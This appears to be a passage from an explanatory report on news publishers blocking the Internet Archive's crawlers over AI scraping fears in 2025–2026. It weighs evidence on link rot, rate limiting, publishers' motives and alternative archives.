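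A missing snapshot doesn't prove that a publisher blocked the Archive's crawlers. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet*, found that the number of snapshots of 100 publications' home pages fell by 87% between May and October 2025 because of a "breakdown" in some of the Archive's own archiving projects. Anyone using snapshot counts from that year to measure the effect of publishers' blocks will have to separate it from the effect of the breakdown.

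### Journalists and the Archive respond

In April 2026 more than 100 journalists signed a letter thanking the Archive for the Wayback Machine. The campaign group Fight for the Future organised the letter, and two signatories handed it to Archive staff on stage at WikiCredCon, an annual Wikipedia event. The letter, as quoted in Fight for the Future's *100+ Journalists Applaud the Internet Archive’s Role In Preserving the Public Record* (2026), praises the Archive for not getting around paywalls and for working with news organisations. It doesn't demand any particular policy from publishers. It had more than 200 signatures by early May and 275 in June.

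On 3 May the group started a separate petition, open to everyone, asking the heads of major news outlets, including the *Times*, *The Atlantic* and *USA Today*, to commit publicly to working with the Archive. By 9 June it had more than 20,000 signatures, according to Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026).

Some of the journalists explained how they use the Wayback Machine. Brishti Basu had reported on misleading statements in a Vancouver Police Department press release. After the department changed the release and accused Basu of falsifying information, Basu used a snapshot to show the original wording. Glenn Kessler, formerly the *Washington Post*'s fact checker, relied on saved copies of the website of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, after the government took it down. These are good arguments for having a Wayback Machine, but newspapers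 that block the Archive's crawlers don't affect the Archive's copies of police and government pages. Steve Rhodes, a former online editor of the *San Francisco Bay Guardian*, gave a more relevant example. Many stories that the newspaper published only online now survive only in the Wayback Machine because the newspaper closed.

Kahle warned in Nieman Lab's January report that limits on libraries would leave the public with less access to the historical record. Graham has replied to publishers in more detail. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), he wrote that the Archive builds the Wayback Machine for human readers and uses rate limiting, filtering and monitoring to prevent abuse. Rate limiting caps how many requests one user can make in a given time, so it slows a program trying to copy a newspaper's whole archive but should never affect someone who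 opens a few snapshots.

Graham said in the May podcast that the Archive had taken steps to "reduce if not eliminate" bulk access, especially to material from certain news organisations, and had limited some functions of the Wayback Machine's interface. It also works with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, to watch for bots. The Archive took some of these measures together with publishers who had raised specific concerns. Its terms of use limit the collections to scholarship and research, but a company willing to ignore a publisher's terms might also ignore the Archive's.

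These defences can also block people who aren't scraping. In February an anonymous reader of Techdirt complained that the Wayback Machine had cut off their access for 15 minutes after two articles, and then indefinitely after a third. This is one person's account, and the Archive may have adjusted its settings since. Another reader, who runs several websites, said AI crawlers had responded to every block by moving to new networks, including home internet connections. Limiting requests from each address is much less effective against a scraper that spreads its requests over thousands of addresses.

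The second reader also proposed a compromise in which publishers could give the Archive a private feed of everything they publish, and the Archive could store it under embargo for future researchers. AI companies would gain nothing from the Archive during the embargo, and the articles would outlast the publishers' websites. *The Guardian* already does part of this, since it lets the crawler in but restricts what people can see.

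Graham told Deck and Tameez in May that the Archive was "in conversation with many publishers". No publishers appear to have announced since then that they have lifted their blocks. The Archive's help page on the dispute, last revised on 26 June and still online in November 2026, doesn't mention any that have. Nieman Lab's total of 382 seems to be the most recent count.

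## Would the public record shrink? The dispute of 2026

In January 2026, Kahle told Nieman Lab that "the public will have less access to the historical record" if publishers limit libraries, a warning Techdirt reprinted. He is plainly right about access, since *The Guardian*'s filter already makes its articles harder to find. In March, EFF went further and warned that future researchers may find huge parts of the record gone.

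The record itself would shrink only if the blocks stop the Archive from taking snapshots, nobody else keeps equivalent copies, and the gap can't be filled later. Kahle hasn't laid the argument out this way, but it depends on all three conditions, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Hard blocks stop the Archive from taking snapshots, but a line in robots.txt may not. The Archive has also imported pages from Common Crawl, a separate nonprofit that copies the web in bulk, but Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, have opted out of Common Crawl.

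Some sites now block crawlers by default. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and *Time* admit only crawlers on an approved list. Under such a rule, an archive can lose access because nobody thought to add it. Academics face the same problem. Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer who works with researchers, pointed out in Future Knowledge's *Preserving the Web in the Age of AI* that people who scrape platforms to look for discrimination use the same tools as everyone else. A court ruling against a commercial scraper may therefore affect them too.

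### How much has gone already

The Archive's favourite evidence of loss is a Pew Research Center study, *When Online Content Disappears*. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) took about 91,000 pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023 and tried to open them in the autumn of 2023. They failed to reach 38% of the pages from 2013 and 25% of the whole sample.

Their test was cautious. They counted a page as gone only if its domain had disappeared or the server returned one of nine error codes. They counted rewritten pages as surviving, as the Old Dominion study did. But the sample covers web pages of every kind, including many that nobody will miss. The team also studied news sites, where 5% of the outgoing links were dead, but it didn't test how many old news articles had survived.

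The team also did not look for copies in web archives. DSHR's Blog's *Pew Research On Link Rot* (2024) found this surprising, since the sample itself came from one. Sawood Alam of the Wayback Machine later looked up Pew's addresses to see which ones the Archive had saved. The body of his post for the Internet Archive explains that it had saved about 38% of the dead pages from 2013, and Alam and Graham (2025), in *Lost, But Preserved*, give the same figure. These saved pages make up about 15% of all the 2013 pages, living and dead. The post's opening and the Internet Archive's help page mistakenly say that the Wayback Machine has rescued roughly 15% of the dead pages, which understates how much the Archive saved.

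For every 100 pages, Alam's figures work out roughly as follows:

| Sample | Dead | Dead but saved in the Wayback Machine | Dead with no copy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages from 2013 | 38 | 14 | 24 |
| General pages, 2013 to 2023 | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| All of Pew's addresses, including links from news, government and Wikipedia pages | 26 | 16 | 10 |

So the Archive had saved between a third and two-thirds of the dead pages. The lower end is probably the better guide, because the Archive has imported recent pages from Common Crawl, where Pew got its sample, and was bound to hold nearly everything from the last three years. However, Alam didn't count copies in other archives.

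Without the Archive, 38 of every 100 pages from 2013 would be lost instead of 24. But the Archive missed most of the dead pages from that year, and few of those losses can have anything to do with AI. Across all of Pew's addresses, another 18 in 100 were still online but had no snapshot, so publishers' blocks would widen a gap that was already large.

The Archive does much better with pages that newspapers link to. Alam collected 88,000 outside links from *New York Times* articles published in 2013. Of every 100 links, 40 were dead, and the Archive had copies of 38 of those. He warns that this overstates the Archive's coverage, because he could only use *Times* articles it already held, and it tends to save what those articles link to. So if blocking keeps the Archive from reading the *Times*, it may also miss some of the obscure reports and blogs that the *Times* links to, a problem the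 two sides have hardly discussed. Its other feeds of new addresses would catch some of them.

### The publishers' case

When the *Times* complained of "unfettered access", it mentioned AI companies in particular. USA Today Co. said it was protecting its intellectual property.

*The Guardian*'s logs showed that the Archive's crawler visited often. Robert Hahn, who runs the newspaper's business affairs and licensing, said AI companies want structured databases and that the Archive's API was "an obvious place to plug their own machines into", as quoted by Pixel Envy. He thought the Wayback Machine was "less risky" because its data is less orderly. Withdrawing articles from the API addresses most of that worry, and hiding them from people who look them up one at a time seems to add little protection. Hahn also said the Archive "tends to be good citizens", according to Nieman Lab's *The Weekly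 Wrap* (2026).

Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* calls the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource", but he fears that whatever goes into it will reach the big AI companies and "everybody who's building some kind of subsidiary AI". His point about subsidiary AI is the stronger one, because a publisher can negotiate with OpenAI or sue it but would struggle even to identify hundreds of small developers.

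The *Baltimore Banner* has a different concern, which is about chatbots looking up stories rather than training on them. Its chief technology officer, quoted in Gadget Review's *Why 340+ News Outlets Are Blocking History*, wasn't sure that ChatGPT would credit the newspaper for a story it found in the Wayback Machine. Credit matters to a local newspaper that needs readers to visit its site. AI companies could solve this without a block by labelling sources better.

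Trend Reader (2026), an unsigned article, says that people on Reddit share archive.org links to get around paywalls, but gives no examples. This is plausible because a snapshot contains whatever the newspaper's server sent to the crawler, and a newspaper that gives each visitor a few free articles may send the whole text. The publisher can prevent this by sending the crawler only what a non-subscriber would see. A better-known tool for getting around paywalls is archive.today, an unrelated site whose operator is anonymous.

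### What a closed archive is worth

AI companies now pay to license old articles. Suppose a newspaper asks one for $10 million for its back catalogue. If the company can collect most of the same articles from an archive for the cost of running a scraper, it will offer less, though it may still pay something for cleaner data and protection from a lawsuit. If the newspaper closes off the archive's copies, it gains straight away, but readers and historians, who have no part in the deal, lose access to them.

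Mike Masnick, who founded Techdirt, thinks this explains the blocks. He told Future Knowledge that publishers are "using that just to help them in their negotiations". Gordon Whiting makes the same point in Newsjunkie's *Gordon Whiting on AI, news publishers, public archives*: "The less leaky you make it, the more power you have at the table". Both men are guessing at motives from outside, and Whiting says so, but the guess fits what publishers do. Hackaday notes that publishers are generally happy for ProQuest and LexisNexis, which charge for access, to keep their articles, so they seem to object only to free copies.

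Publishers may also have practical reasons for blocking every bot. Albert suggested that their lawyers may find this simpler than explaining why one bot may copy and another may not. Small sites often can't tell one bot from another and know only that their bandwidth bills have soared. This second reason may better explain why an independent local site blocks bots than why a chain with 200 newspapers does.

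### Has anyone scraped news through the Wayback Machine?

No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. *The Guardian* said it had no documented case of this and was acting preemptively. Graham, writing for Techdirt, called the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded".

"Unfounded" is too strong. Requests for a snapshot go to the Archive's servers, so they don't appear in the newspaper's own logs, and AI companies rarely say exactly what they trained on. Publishers would therefore have little evidence of proxy scraping even if it were common. The Archive is much better placed to detect it.

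Some Wayback Machine snapshots did end up as training data. The *Washington Post* found in 2023 that the site was in C4, a dataset made from Common Crawl that Google and Meta used to train earlier language models, although this doesn't tell us how many of the snapshots were news articles. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University who sympathises with the Archive, says companies like OpenAI use both the Archive and Common Crawl, and he calls the two nonprofits "collateral damage".

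Also in 2023, an AI company sent the Archive so many requests that the site went down. According to a passage from Nieman Lab that a reader posted on Techdirt, the Archive blocked the machines twice and then publicly asked people to scrape it respectfully. The company apologised, stopped and made a donation. It wanted the text of public domain works, so the incident shows that AI companies want the Archive's collections but isn't evidence that they took newspapers from it. Still, Kahle can't have reassured publishers when he wrote that people who want material in bulk "should start slowly, and ramp up". In January 2026 the robots.txt file on archive.org still barred no AI crawlers and included the line "Please crawl our files".

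Graham answers that the Wayback Machine is different from the rest of the Archive. The files behind it are mostly closed to the public, and readers get one page at a time through what he calls a "thin straw". Common Crawl, by contrast, exists to distribute web pages in bulk, so the publishers' fear applies much more to it than to the Wayback Machine. That fear could become more realistic for the Wayback Machine, though. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* argues that as publishers block or charge for direct scraping, public archives become the easiest source left.

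Graham, Masnick and EFF also argue that shutting out the Archive won't stop AI. They are surely right, since AI companies can scrape newspapers directly, buy licences or reuse the copies they already have. But publishers can benefit just by making one free source less useful, and a block may do that.

The better objection is that publishers gain little by blocking the Archive. It already limits downloads, and blocking new snapshots doesn't remove the decades of older articles it already holds. Masnick adds that publishers may disappear from the answers AI tools give, and says his own fact-checking software increasingly can't open the articles he cites. A publisher that sells licences can reply that its paying customers will still have the text.

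### Who else keeps copies

Most newspapers keep their own articles, at least while they are in business. Techdirt notes that more than 2,100 newspapers have closed since 2004. The *Rocky Mountain News* shut in 2009 after 150 years. Graham's examples are MTV News, with nearly half a million articles, and Hong Kong's *Apple Daily* and *Stand News*, which closed for political reasons. He says people can now read them only in the Wayback Machine.

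Even a publisher that survives is an unreliable source on its own changes. Fortune points out that outside copies let people hold a news outlet to account when it revises a story. Graham's team also produces affidavits for courts hundreds of times a year to vouch for snapshots. For the *Times*, a bot on Bluesky and Mastodon is a partial substitute for outside copies. It posts the newspaper's headline changes, sometimes within 20 minutes. According to Albert, it probably works from the newspaper's own feed, so it can't show changes further down the story.

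Commercial databases are the strongest substitute for the Wayback Machine as a source of articles' text. A historian at a university that subscribes to ProQuest may hardly notice that the Wayback Machine has stopped saving a newspaper, but someone without a subscription will. Dave Hansen, who directs Authors Alliance, recalled a library negotiating with a large newspaper over data licences that cost six figures. A database may also leave out the page's layout, or a version that was online for an hour. If the public record means what anyone can consult, an article that survives only in a commercial database is mostly no longer part of it.

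Kahle thinks national libraries should do this work but often can't. He told Mooney that the Swiss National Library, for example, has spent 25 years asking owners for permission to save their websites. It has about 15,000 of the five million it thinks it should have. He said you can see them only in Bern, on the one terminal in a room with a sign that forbids cameras.

The Swiss National Library's own account differs on several points. Its web archive began in 2008, according to IIPC's *Schweizerische Nationalbibliothek*, an entry in a directory of web archives. The library's *Websites* page puts the collection at more than 20,000 sites, which people can also view at partner libraries. Its *FAQ on web archiving* says the library notifies site owners and archives their sites unless they object. The library's crawler ignores robots.txt, so the library is bolder in that respect than Kahle suggests.

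Switzerland is still not a substitute. Even 20,000 sites would be only 0.4% of Kahle's five million. The library usually copies a site every two years, too seldom to follow a news story, and readers may not print or save anything. The collection is selective partly because Swiss law doesn't require publishers to deposit online material. A country with such a law could collect far more, though copyright might still require readers to view it in the library building.

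Other web archives hold some of the same pages, but usually far fewer copies. When Alam and Graham searched several archives for the Smithsonian's home page, they found 13,263 copies in the Wayback Machine, 651 in the Library of Congress's archive and 321 in Portugal's. This is one famous page, chosen to demonstrate a search tool, and a local newspaper's story about a school board is unlikely to be archived as widely.

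If publishers block the Internet Archive, readers who can't find a page in the Wayback Machine may turn to archive.today, also known as archive.is. Unlike the Internet Archive, it doesn't remove pages on request, and it ignores requests not to archive a site. Albert mentioned allegations that it had used a fake security check to flood a critic's website with traffic.

### Filling the gap later

The loss that EFF calls "possibly irreversible" can often be reversed. If a newspaper lifts its block in five years, the Archive can copy whatever is still on the site, and the publisher can supply the rest from its own files. But nobody can recover the first version of an edited story if the publisher didn't keep it, or the home page as readers saw it on election night. If a newspaper closes while it is blocking the Archive, everything on its site may be lost.

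That last risk is greatest for local news, which accounts for most of the sites in Nieman Lab's count. B.J. Mendelson edits *The Monroe Gazette*, a newsletter covering a part of New York State with few newspapers left, and relies on old stories from outlets that have closed. Copies of the *Times* will probably survive in databases and research libraries whether or not it blocks the Archive's crawler, but it is much less clear who would keep the last ten years of a small-town daily.

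The Techdirt reader who proposed a private feed for the Archive saw that keeping copies closed for some years would protect against this. But it is hard to decide how long to keep them closed. AI companies want old text as well as new, so a publisher selling its back catalogue might insist on decades. Historians could accept that, but a closed copy would be no use to a reporter who wants to check what an article said last week.

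The Archive is also trying to persuade newsrooms to save their own work. In December 2025 it joined two journalism organisations, the Poynter Institute and Investigative Reporters and Editors, to train 33 news outlets in archiving. The aim is to reach 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027, according to a Nieman Lab passage quoted by Techdirt, although Graham spoke in May as if more than 300 were already taking part. The programme should help small newspapers that want their work preserved but don't know how to do it, though it can't do much about a chain that has decided to keep the Archive out.
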